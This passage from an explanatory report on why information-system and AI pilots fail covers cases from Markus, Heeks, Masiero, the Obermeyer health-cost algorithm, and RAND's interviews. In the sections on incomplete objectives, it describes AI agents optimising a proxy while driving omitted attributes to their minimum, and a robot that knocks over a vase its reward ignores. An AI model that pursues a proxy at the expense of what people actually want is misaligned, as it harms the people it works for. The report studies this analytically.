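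The project took 27 months instead of the planned 14, so it was 93% over schedule. Accounts of the study, including *Research on Information Systems Failures and Successes* (Dwivedi, Wastell and colleagues, 2015), usually say it was 193% over schedule, but 193% is the actual duration as a percentage of the planned one. They also usually say it was 419% over budget. If that figure contains the same error, the project cost about four times its budget, and if not, about five times.

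The developers said they reached their verdict because the software did what it was supposed to do, the technical problems were hard, and the team was small and worked well. They blamed the delay on estimates that were unrealistic from the start. They also said a cancelled project could be a success if they learned something they could use on the next one. Developers have an interest in that view, and Glass reports only their side, so the study does not show whether the instrument was worth its cost.

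Dwivedi and colleagues point out that each group tends to judge a system by its own standard. Developers look at technical quality, project managers at time and cost, and executives at financial return, while researchers who study users look at whether they are satisfied and keep using the system. After an AI pilot, the data scientists may be pleased with a model that is 95% accurate while the finance director sees no saving, so a survey's verdict on the pilot can depend on which of them answers.

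### Why the accountants resisted

In a 1983 article, M. Lynne Markus tested rival explanations of why staff resist a new system. Much of the evidence appears in her 1980 working paper, *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, which reconstructs the history of a financial information system, FIS, at a large chemical and energy manufacturer she called the Golden Triangle Corporation.

Before FIS, accountants in each division kept their own transaction records and sent summaries to headquarters. They had considerable freedom in how they summarised the data, and could explain anything unusual before others saw it. When FIS started up in January 1975, divisional accountants had to enter every transaction into a single database, which the headquarters accountants controlled and could search at any time. The headquarters accountants were delighted, but the divisional accountants wrote angry memos,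 one of which described FIS as "running people rather than people utilizing the system". One division kept its old ledgers alongside FIS for two years, until someone took them away.

LibreTexts' *Positivist Case Research Exemplar*, a textbook chapter, presents the 1983 article as a model of how to test theories with a single case. Markus considered three explanations. The first was the people, since the divisional accountants might have disliked computers or change in general. The second was the system, since FIS might have been badly designed. The third was the interaction between them, meaning how the system affected the accountants' position.

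Markus could tell the explanations apart because the company changed some things and not others. One accountant who had helped to design FIS at headquarters turned against it after moving to a division, whereas the accountant's attitude would have stayed the same if personality were the cause. The system also had design faults. The computer often went down, reports came late, and an accountant might wait a week to learn that an entry had gone to an account the system did not recognise. The company had fixed most of these problems by March 1978, which would have ended the resistance if design faults were the cause, but the divisional accountants were still resisting a year later. The interaction explanation predicts that people who lose control over information will resist and people who gain it will not, and this held both before and after the repairs.

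In the working paper, Markus also considers the idea that users resist systems when nobody has consulted them. FIS fits this explanation, since headquarters asked the divisional accountants for nothing until two years into the design. A case from a second company, which Markus called JHM, does not fit it. A division manager there held a long series of meetings with two plants to design a production control system, which was based on software that one of them, Athens, already used. Athens took little part in the design and then avoided using the system for years. It supplied parts to the other plant, often late, and scrapped about 40% of what it made. The new system would have let headquarters and the other plant see how far behind Athens was, and consulting Athens did not remove that threat.

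But Markus's evidence does not fully rule out a fault in the system. The repairs made FIS faster and easier to use, but the divisional accountants also needed profit reports for each product. FIS could produce these only if the accountants gave every transaction one of a thousand commodity codes, while their own system already produced them with no extra work. Markus sees this as a struggle over who would control profit reporting, but it could equally be a serious design fault that the repairs did not fix.

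The Athens plant raises a similar doubt. Its production controllers began using the new system in early 1979, when orders picked up and they could no longer plan production in their heads. Those responsible for the most products used it most. Markus argues that they used it because it gave them power, on the theory that people gain power from anything that helps them cope with uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that the system had become useful to them. Markus calls evidence from two cases "little more than suggestive". Hansen, Lyytinen and Markus (2006) report in *The Legacy of "Power and Politics" in Disciplinary Discourse* that a conference panel in 2000 still considered the article's main insights relevant, although standards of method had changed since 1983.

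### Fit between a tool and the work

In 1995, Dale Goodhue and Ronald Thompson developed the idea of usefulness into a theory of task-technology fit, which they defined as the degree to which a technology helps a person with the tasks that make up their job. In their model, a tool improves performance only if people use it and it fits their tasks, so high usage alone is not evidence of benefit. A company can order its staff to use an unsuitable tool and get both high usage and worse work. Goodhue and Thompson found moderate support for the model in a survey of more than 600 people at two companies. But the respondents rated both the systems and their own performance, so people who liked a system may have rated both highly.

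Diane Strong and Olga Volkoff applied the idea of fit to whole organisations in 2010. They studied an enterprise system, a single software package that runs functions such as purchasing, finance and production across a company, and identified six kinds of misfit. The contract tool could have any of them.

| Misfit | How it might appear in the contract tool |
|---|---|
| Functionality | It summarises contracts but cannot compare them with the company's standard terms |
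| Data | It reads the archive of signed contracts, not the current drafts |
| Usability | Lawyers have to upload each file by hand and wait for the result |
| Role | Warnings go to junior staff who have no authority to act on them |
| Control | It blocks every contract with an unusual clause, however trivial |
| Organisational culture | It ranks lawyers by speed in a department that values caution |

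Strong and Volkoff also distinguished deficiencies, where a system lacks something the organisation needs, from impositions, where it forces an unwanted way of working. In the table, the missing comparison is a deficiency and the blocked contracts are an imposition. A buyer who only checks a product against a list of required features will find the deficiencies but may not notice the impositions until staff start using the product.

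### The gap between design and reality

Richard Heeks, a researcher on computing in the public sector and in developing countries, attributes failure to a gap between what a system's designers assumed and the conditions in which it is used, with a wider gap bringing a higher risk. Heeks, Mundy and Salazar (1999), in *Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail*, measure the gap on seven dimensions: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management and structures, and other resources (money and time).

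One of their cases is a British hospital's pilot of an expert system, an AI program that applies rules to reach the kind of conclusion a specialist would. The system was for coloscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, and technical staff did most of the design.

| Dimension | What the design assumed | What the hospital was like | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Staff would want statistics on coloscopy | There was no significant demand for them | Large |
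| Technology | Fairly powerful computing equipment | The existing equipment was very different | Large |
| Processes | The program would automate many decisions | People made those decisions | Large |
| Objectives and values | Automation was desirable | Medical staff feared it, and senior managers had other priorities | Large |
| Staffing and skills | Staff could manage a program that was hard to use | Too few had the time or expertise | Large |
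| Management and structures | Little change | Little change needed | Small |
| Other resources | Time and money to run a costly system | The hospital could not easily spare either | Large |

The hospital abandoned the pilot. The information gap is a misspecified objective, since the program produced statistics that hardly anyone wanted. Most of the other gaps are problems of organisational fit. Because there were six large gaps, probably no single change would have saved the pilot. A more capable program might have widened the gaps in processes and values by automating even more of the doctors' decisions.

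Heeks and colleagues contrast this with ComputerLink, which connected 26 AIDS patients at home with each other and with an electronic encyclopaedia. It ran on basic computers, needed only occasional supervision from one nurse, and supported what the patients already did, looking for information and talking to one another. Each patient used it about 300 times in six months.

However, Heeks and colleagues point out that a system with no gap at all would change nothing, and organisations buy systems to bring about change. Larger changes may bring larger benefits, but they carry a higher risk of failure. A company that only pilots tools for summarising meetings may therefore report a low failure rate and gain little. Heeks and colleagues suggest changing fewer dimensions at once, for example by introducing new technology while leaving staff roles as they are.

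They also describe replication failure, in which a system succeeds at its pilot site but cannot be repeated elsewhere. Pilots are especially prone to this because organisations tend to run them where the gaps are smallest, with keen volunteers, tidy data and a supportive manager. A successful trial is then weak evidence that the system will work in the next department.

### A system that people used and that still failed

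In the Indian state of Kerala, poor households need a ration card to buy subsidised rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene. By August 2010 about 600,000 applications were waiting. The following month the state launched the Ration Card Management System, which let people apply online, usually at government internet centres. For *The Origins of Failure*, Masiero (2016) interviewed 126 people involved with the ration programme in 2011 and 2012, including officials, software designers and applicants. She found that online applications had almost entirely replaced paper ones. People found applying online quicker than queuing at an office, but they still waited a long time for their cards, often past the date printed on their receipts.

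All the applications still went to one office in the state capital, which had too few staff to handle them. The office hardly followed the guidelines that existed for computerising its work, and its employees had received no IT training. The state had automated the step that people could see, but not the office's processing of applications, which was the bottleneck. Masiero calls this an archetypal expectation failure, since the developers had completed the system and people were using it as intended.

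In *Design-intentionality gaps* (2012), an earlier paper on the same system, Masiero argued that Heeks's theory explains systems that people do not use, but not systems like this one. In the 2016 paper, Masiero does apply the theory, treating the case as a gap in objectives because people wanted faster cards and the design could not deliver them, but argues that the theory does not explain why the gap arose. Masiero checked several possible reasons. The designers had worked closely with the department that ran the rationing office, so they probably knew where applications got stuck. Less technologically advanced states already used similar software, and it would have cost no more than other systems Kerala was buying.

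Masiero was left with a political explanation. The launch came shortly before the 2011 state elections, and voters could see an online application form but not a better-run back office. Ruling out the other reasons makes this plausible, but she infers the motive mainly from the timing and from Kerala's tradition of political activism, and such broad features of a society can explain almost any outcome.

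An AI pilot could easily repeat Kerala's mistake. An assistant that helps citizens complete an application in two minutes would impress people in a demonstration and please its users, but it would not shorten the wait if one overworked office still had to approve every application.

### Lists of factors and explanations in hindsight

Researchers have also compiled lists of factors that go with success or failure. Dwivedi and colleagues cite a review that found 43 proposed determinants of success, and a study that identified 36 "classic mistakes" across 99 projects, including insufficient planning, unrealistic expectations and lack of user involvement. They report that this work is often criticised for naming factors without explaining how they lead to failure.

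The lists are also hard to use for prediction. Linberg's project had poor estimates, too few resources and unrealistic expectations, all on the list of classic mistakes, yet it produced software that worked. Many successful projects probably have a few of these faults, but researchers are less likely to look for them there. In *The Causes of Project Failure*, Pinto and Mantel (1990) studied 97 projects that their own managers or parent organisations had identified as failures. The factors linked to failure varied with the definition of failure, the type of project and the stage it had reached. A manager would therefore need to know how a project was going to fail before knowing which factors to watch.

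Some of the models do better. Dwivedi and colleagues note that many studies support William DeLone and Ephraim McLean's model of success, which connects the quality of a system and its information to use, satisfaction and benefits. But its predictors include satisfaction and use, which a company can measure only after staff have started using the system, so the model is more helpful for evaluating a pilot than for deciding whether to run one.

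The case studies have the same weakness. Markus, Heeks and colleagues, and Masiero all explained outcomes they already knew. An analyst who knows that a hospital abandoned its expert system can easily call six of the gaps large. A fair test would rate a group of projects before launch, record the predictions and follow them all, including the successful ones. Both Heeks's dimensions and Markus's question about who gains and loses control would suit such a test, because an organisation can assess them in advance.

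### What changes with AI

These theories mostly assume that a system does what its designers built it to do. FIS did not record fictitious transactions, and the accountants argued about who could see the figures and what else the system was useful for. None of Heeks's seven dimensions clearly covers an assistant that misreads a contract, so anyone applying the framework to an AI pilot has to assess accuracy separately.

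AI output also varies, which makes correspondence failure harder to detect. A conventional program that applies a tax rule correctly today will do so tomorrow, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, which is why Ahuja repeated every run three times. If the contract tool handles 97% of contracts correctly, a demonstration on 20 contracts has a 54% chance of showing no errors, but the lawyers should expect about 12 errors over a year of 400 contracts. A written requirement for such a tool needs to state an acceptable error rate and a test large enough to check it.

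In other ways AI should fit people's work more easily than older software. The divisional accountants could not ask FIS for a different report, but chatbot users can ask for a different output, as the corporate lawyer in the NANDA study did with her drafts. However, each user has to specify the task, so specification mismatch can now occur in a single instruction as well as in a project brief.

Finally, an AI tool can change after an organisation has bought it, because the supplier may replace the underlying model. A rating on Heeks's dimensions may then go out of date within months, even if nothing in the organisation has changed. Model updates also make it harder to use Markus's method of looking at what happened after each change. She knew when the company had repaired FIS and could check whether resistance continued. If a supplier updates its model in the same month that a company retrains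 its staff, and usage then rises, nobody can tell which change caused it. An organisation can reduce this problem by recording which model version it is using and rerunning a fixed set of test cases after every update.

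## How a stated objective comes to differ from what was wanted

Organisations were measuring the wrong thing long before they had AI. Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995, first published 1975) collects cases from medicine, universities, politics and business in which an organisation rewarded one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. One case was an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers who were paid too much mostly kept quiet. The company also tracked the share of claims paid within two days, so writing to a surgeon to clear up an ambiguous claim counted against staff, and new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

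Kerr blamed this partly on managers' attraction to simple numbers and to behaviour they can easily see. His cases show that the problem occurs but not how often, and a better measure alone may not solve it. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter on management control, criticises later researchers for treating measurement and pay as sufficient to produce the behaviour a company wants and neglecting its other ways of influencing staff.

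The insurer's staff at least knew that overpaying was wrong, and a conscientious clerk could write to the surgeon anyway. A model that learned from their past decisions would also pay doubtful claims, and nothing in the data would mark those payments as mistakes.

### From a business aim to an acceptance test

In an AI project, several steps separate what an organisation wants from what its system does. Suppose a company is losing customers and pilots an AI assistant on its support desk.

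| Step | At the support desk | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Business aim | Keep customers who run into a problem | The reasons customers leave, if nobody has asked them |
| Problem statement | Answer support requests faster | Whether the answers solve the problem |
| Proxy | Average time to close a request | Customers who give up, or who write again the next day |
| Training data or prompt | Past chats, or an instruction to deal with requests quickly and politely | Phone calls, and what experienced staff know but never write down |
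| Acceptance test | Close 90% of 500 old requests in under two minutes | Everything the earlier steps left out |

Often a different person takes each step. A director sets the aim, a manager writes the problem statement, a data scientist picks the proxy and an engineer assembles the data. Each can work competently with what the last person handed over, and the result can still be wrong. The next section covers Samir Passi and Solon Barocas's study of data scientists doing this work at a company.

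A problem statement can contain a guess about causes. A company that wants faster support in order to keep its customers assumes that they leave because they have to wait. If they leave because the product breaks, an assistant that replies faster will not keep them. The measure used to stand in for the goal also often depends on what is already in the database. Support software automatically records when tickets open and close, but finding out whether a customer's problem has gone away means asking the customer.

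Training data carry past practice into the new system. If staff used to close awkward chats by telling customers to phone, a model trained on those chats will do the same. A system that runs on a prompt avoids some of this, but whoever writes the prompt has to spell out what good staff do without thinking, such as checking whether a customer has already written twice this week. A later section covers what AI agents do when such instructions are incomplete.

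The acceptance test is the last chance to catch a mistake, but it usually relies on the same records and measure used to set the objective. An assistant that cannot handle the requests will fail the test, which reveals a capability limit, but a misspecified objective goes undetected because it defines what counts as a pass.

### Health cost in place of health need

A well-measured example comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that health systems across the country were already using to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

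The health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, so they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The developer then measured need by the cost of a patient's care in the following year, which insurance claims record in detail. This was the normal choice in the industry. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used algorithms.

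Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, scores and objective, along with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker.

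The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But cost did not reflect illness equally, because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and bias between patients and doctors.

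To measure the effect of the target, they trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each had to predict. The table shows the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
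| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, and all three did reasonably well on the others, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Changing the target reduced the bias without any better technology, whereas a more accurate model of cost would have reproduced the gap in spending more faithfully.

Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but they corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

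The study did not measure who benefited from the programme, so the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, though a closer one. It partly depends on diagnosis, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients of its own and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

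Government Technology reported that two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the company behind the product, on 25 October 2019. They told it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. The company said in a statement that researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost", although the model's ability to predict cost was not in dispute.

Other researchers have returned to the case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) argues that adding inputs can make predictions worse when the target is a flawed proxy. Living near a hospital might raise someone's spending without making them any sicker, and a model that used this information would rank the wrong people higher.

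Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used synthetic records that the 2019 team had generated from the real ones. They converted the cost-based score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, against an actual 1.36. But the prediction was 0.78 too low for the sickest third of the records, and too high for everyone else. Black patients were over-represented in that third. A check on the overall average would have missed the underprediction for the people the programme was for. Synthetic records cannot show how large these errors are among real patients.

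### Optimising part of what matters

The care-management algorithm only ranked patients. A system that keeps acting to raise its measure can do more damage. For example, suppose the support desk has 100 units of effort to divide between speed, *s*, and resolution, *r*, meaning solving the customer's problem. The value to the company is √*s* + √*r*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The company measures only speed, so its proxy is √*s*.

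| Speed / resolution | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 | 6.32 | 14.07 |
| 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 70 / 30 | 8.37 | 13.84 |
| 100 / 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

From 40/60, a little pressure to work faster helps, because the desk was slightly too slow. Past 50/50, the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. At 100/0, the true value is the lowest possible when all 100 units are used. A three-month pilot that moved the desk from 40/60 to 50/50 would look like a success on both measures. Managers might then roll out the assistant with the same target and let the split move to 70/30. Klarna, a payments company whose AI customer service is among the case histories below, had to weigh speed against quality in practice.

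Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about objectives that omit something a person wants. In their model, the world has several attributes and a person always prefers more of each, but a shared limit on resources prevents them from all rising together. The person gives an AI agent an objective that leaves out at least one attribute, and the agent raises that objective as far as the limit allows. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level, since any resources left there could have gone towards the objective.

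That outcome is not always bad, so the main theorem needs two more conditions. First, trade-offs must get worse the further they go, as when the person gains less and less from each extra unit of an attribute. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. Under these conditions, every incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off, however carefully they chose it, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attribute can fall low enough. At the support desk, resolution cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at about 4.

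The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but they measure only the first two. As the system optimises, the total value rises, levels off and then drops, whichever two attributes they measure.

The assumption of fixed resources matters for AI pilots because companies buy AI to get more work done with the same staff. If the assistant doubled the desk's capacity to 200 units and put everything into speed, the true value would be √200, or 14.14, the same as the best split gave before. The company would be no worse off than when it started, but it would miss the value of 20 that a 100/100 split would give. A company can therefore keep a crude objective for a long time if the AI is productive enough.

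Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has listed the omitted attributes, and a desk already using all its effort could not improve one attribute without taking effort from another. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective so that it covers whatever is currently worth most. At 40/60, an extra unit of speed is worth about 0.079 and an extra unit of resolution 0.065, so rewarding speed is right. At 50/50 they are equal, and the manager should stop rewarding speed. Revising the objective works only if the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react, which is a reason to review a pilot's measures more often as the system gets faster.

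### Why nobody can write the whole objective down

Adding resolution to the support desk's target would still leave out fairness, privacy and whatever else nobody thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that any instruction is normally incomplete in this way. They compare an AI's objective to a contract. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that a complete contract, one that specifies what should happen in every circumstance, is nearly always impossible.

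Some of the reasons carry over directly to AI. People cannot foresee every circumstance, and working out the ones they could foresee takes time and money. Some things that matter are impossible to verify or, for AI, to turn into a signal that a system can learn from. Sometimes people leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later, as when a company runs a pilot with a rough brief that it plans to refine.

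Incomplete contracts mostly work because law, custom and reputation fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier research on AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not account for vases. A human worker on the same terms walks round it. Her contract does not mention vases either, but she knows that a court would read into it an obligation to take care, that her employer could dismiss her, and that she would feel ashamed.

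Programming a list of norms would not solve the problem, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need for injured people, the vase hardly matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that an AI system will need some way to consult a community's norms, as the worker does.

They were writing about systems that learned from a reward signal and little else. A current language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so its output will usually reflect the fact that people dislike broken vases. It is less likely to reflect the norms of one particular office. In the contract example, the tool could not infer from general knowledge that these lawyers already know the standard terms and want only the exceptions. A new colleague would learn this within a day, by watching others or by getting it wrong once.

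In economic work that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on, an employer who can measure only one of two tasks may do better to reward that task weakly, because a strong reward pulls effort away from the other. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, encourages them to spend time on test practice at the expense of creative problem-solving. For the same reason, it might be useful for the support desk to track closing time but dangerous to maximise it.

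### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even when the objective is sound, an acceptance test may not show how a system will behave in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use.

Researchers trained the same image-recognition model 50 times, changing only the random numbers that start the training. The models scored almost the same on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated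 images.

The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions, again with different random starts, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The versions differed more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

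A simple epidemic model shows why this happens. Early in an outbreak, case counts show only how fast infections are growing. A disease that spreads quickly but leaves people infectious for a short time can produce the same early curve as one that spreads more slowly but leaves them infectious for longer. Models of both diseases fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

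Underspecification is a different problem from a bad proxy. Any accurate model of cost would have had the same fault as the care-management algorithm, so retraining would not have removed it. Some versions of the retinal model may well have suited the new camera, but the ordinary test could not identify them. Two clinics could follow the same procedure, pass the same test and get different results in use, and each would probably attribute its results to its own staff.

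D'Amour and colleagues studied models that organisations train themselves, whereas many companies now buy a finished language model. These buyers do not face the same variation from random starting values in training, but they still have to choose between products, versions and prompts that may all score the same on their test. Equal scores do not show which one will handle requests that the test does not contain.

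### Finding a mismatch before the failure

It is easy to blame any pilot's failure on a wrong objective. If every objective is incomplete, someone who looks for a missing requirement only after a failure will always find one. Successful pilots had incomplete objectives too, so incompleteness alone can't predict which pilots will fail.

A project team should say in advance what it would expect to see if the objective were wrong. In that case, the proxy can improve while a second measure, closer to the intent, stays flat or gets worse. For example, a support desk that judges its AI assistant by closing times could predict that if those times fall only because the assistant dismisses people, more customers will write again within a week. If closing times and repeat requests both fall and the pilot still fails, the explanation was wrong, and the team should look for a capability limit or poor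 organisational fit. D'Amour and colleagues similarly recommend writing down the behaviour an application requires, then designing tests that could prove the model lacks it.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary checks would have caught the problem with the care-management algorithm. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that a pre-launch audit comparing predicted cost with clinical records for each group would have exposed it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the use of cost, since it is well measured and easy to predict. Both are probably right, because they describe different checks, and an audit that tests a cost model only against cost would miss the problem. Modenesi and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which worked only because the data included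 a better measure of health.

A team can compare possible targets on a small sample before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the care-management data, to choose among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The method's developers already knew which target was biased, so a stronger test would use a case where nobody knows the answer yet.

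Companies increasingly use one AI model to score the work of another, which adds a further proxy. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) simulated a choice between several service systems in which an AI judge scored every case with some bias. Choosing by the judge's scores alone never identified the best system. Having people check some of the cases did, and adjusting the rate of checking as results came in cost about 10% less than checking at a fixed rate. Because the bias was built in, the simulation does not show how biased real judges are, but it does show that more biased scores cannot replace a few true outcomes.

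Many office tasks allow an even cheaper test that requires no AI. Before building the contract tool, the company could ask an experienced lawyer to write ten excellent summaries and give them to colleagues. If the colleagues still read the contracts in full, the brief is wrong and even a perfect model would not help. The test would not reveal that the finished tool reads contracts only after the company has signed them. It would also not show whether a measure that works at first will fail under pressure, as speed does at the support desk, so the company would still need to track a second measure once the system is in use.

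## What interviews and observation inside companies found

A survey can show that a company dropped an AI project, but it seldom shows how the team came to build the wrong thing. To find that out, researchers have interviewed engineers about past projects or spent months inside a company while people worked on new ones.

### What engineers told RAND

The best-known interviews are in *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), by the American research institute RAND. According to TechSpot, RAND spoke to 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience of building machine-learning models in industry or academia. It asked the two groups different questions, and what the academics described, such as the pull of prestige and publishing, has little relevance to company pilots. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* describes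 the five root causes RAND identified.

| Root cause | Example | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People misunderstand the problem or explain it badly | Leaders ask for the best price without saying what it should achieve | Misspecified objective |
| The organisation lacks suitable data | An online shop records which items people click, but not what else was on the screen | Organisational fit |
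| The team puts the newest technology before the problem | Staff use AI on data that a few if-then rules could have handled | Hard to place, since the AI may work perfectly and still not be worth its cost |
| Infrastructure is inadequate | The production system cannot run a model that worked in testing | Organisational fit |
| The problem is too hard for AI | Leaders, encouraged by sales pitches, expect what AI cannot yet do | Capability limit |

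An online shop may record its customers' clicks but not what else the page showed, and this gap is easy to miss because the shop has plenty of data. A click on a red coat means something different if the page showed thirty coats than if it showed only that one. Companies often keep click records to track sales or satisfy regulators, and a better model cannot recover information that was never recorded.

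Leaders also expected projects to take weeks when they needed months or longer, so teams often handed over unfinished work. Many interviewees thought that agile development, in which programmers work in short fixed periods, suited AI badly because teams can't predict how long exploring a new dataset will take. RAND advises leaders to commit a team to one problem for at least a year. By that standard, three months is often too short for a pilot of a model that the company trains itself.

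In the pricing example, business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They want the most profitable price, but the data scientists don't know this and may look for the price that sells the most items. Suppose the product costs $6 to make, and a perfect model of demand predicts the following sales.

| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Total profit | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
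| $8 | 1,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | 25% |
| $10 | 850 | $8,500 | $3,400 | 40% |
| $12 | 600 | $7,200 | $3,600 | 50% |
| $15 | 100 | $1,500 | $900 | 60% |

The "best price" could mean $8 for the most units sold, $10 for the most revenue, $12 for the most profit or $15 for the highest margin. A more accurate model of demand would not help anyone choose between them. In ITPro's account, the leaders actually needed the price with the greatest profit margin, but a data scientist who took even that literally would choose $15 and lose three-quarters of the possible profit.

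A single question would have cleared up the misunderstanding in the pricing example, but people often don't ask. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Avoid ML Failures by Asking the Right Questions* suggests that employees may want to look as if they already have all the information they need, and that business staff often don't know which parts of their knowledge would help a data scientist. The leaders in the pricing example may have thought it too obvious to mention that a company wants to make a profit.

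### The 80% and the 84%

Many writers cite RAND for the figure that more than 80% of AI projects fail, but it did not come from RAND's interviews. The report, as quoted in *AI Apocalypse*, gives the figure "by some estimates" and adds that it is twice the rate for IT projects without AI. The estimate probably comes from Kahn (2022), *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, a *Fortune* newsletter. Kahn writes that business leaders in "a slew of recent surveys" had put the failure rate between 83% and 92%, but does not name the surveys. The newsletter profiles Arijit Sengupta, the chief executive of Aible, which sells software for building AI systems and promises customers results within 30 days or their money back.

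If that is the source, the 80% figure began as executives' guesses in surveys that readers cannot identify, and became widely known because a respected research institute repeated it. The claim that AI projects fail twice as often as other IT projects would then be no better supported. It also predates ChatGPT, so it cannot describe pilots of generative AI.

Dataconomy credits RAND with finding that 84% of AI implementation failures are "leadership-driven, not technical". RAND interviewed people and did not track a set of projects to their outcomes, so its data cannot show what share of failures had any particular cause. At most, 84% could be the share of interviewees, a few dozen engineers, who blamed leadership. That share need not match the share of failures, because one engineer may have had ten failed projects in mind and another only one, and two colleagues may have described the same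 project.

Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of RAND's interviewees had no management role, so the results may lean towards blaming leaders. An engineer remembers a vague brief and a change of priorities midway, but may not know why the priorities changed, or that the model was less useful than the team thought. Executives have the opposite view. In the NANDA survey, as Wiblin stresses, the most common barrier was people's unwillingness to adopt new tools. Both groups probably describe real problems, but neither is well placed to notice the ones it causes.

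RAND's interviewees blamed technical staff as well as managers, and the report puts these bottom-up failures in a separate category. They also named immature technology as a cause. Yet INFORMS (2026), the American society for operations research and analytics, cites RAND's interviews, a synthesis of industry surveys and a survey of practitioners as three studies that "converged" on the finding that projects fail for reasons unrelated to the sophistication of their algorithms. When studies all rely on practitioners' accounts of what went wrong, their findings may agree because practitioners share a point of view, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three different methods would be.

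### Two projects at a fashion company

For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) observed a corporate data science team for six months and saw it make decisions before anyone knew how they would turn out. They found that turning a business aim into something a model can predict is uncertain work that involves many people, and that a team can choose one version of the problem even when another seems ethically preferable. They argue that the fairness of a project often depends as much on this choice as on the model. The researchers who studied the care-management algorithm could measure the effect of predicting cost instead of illness, but they had not seen the developer make that choice.

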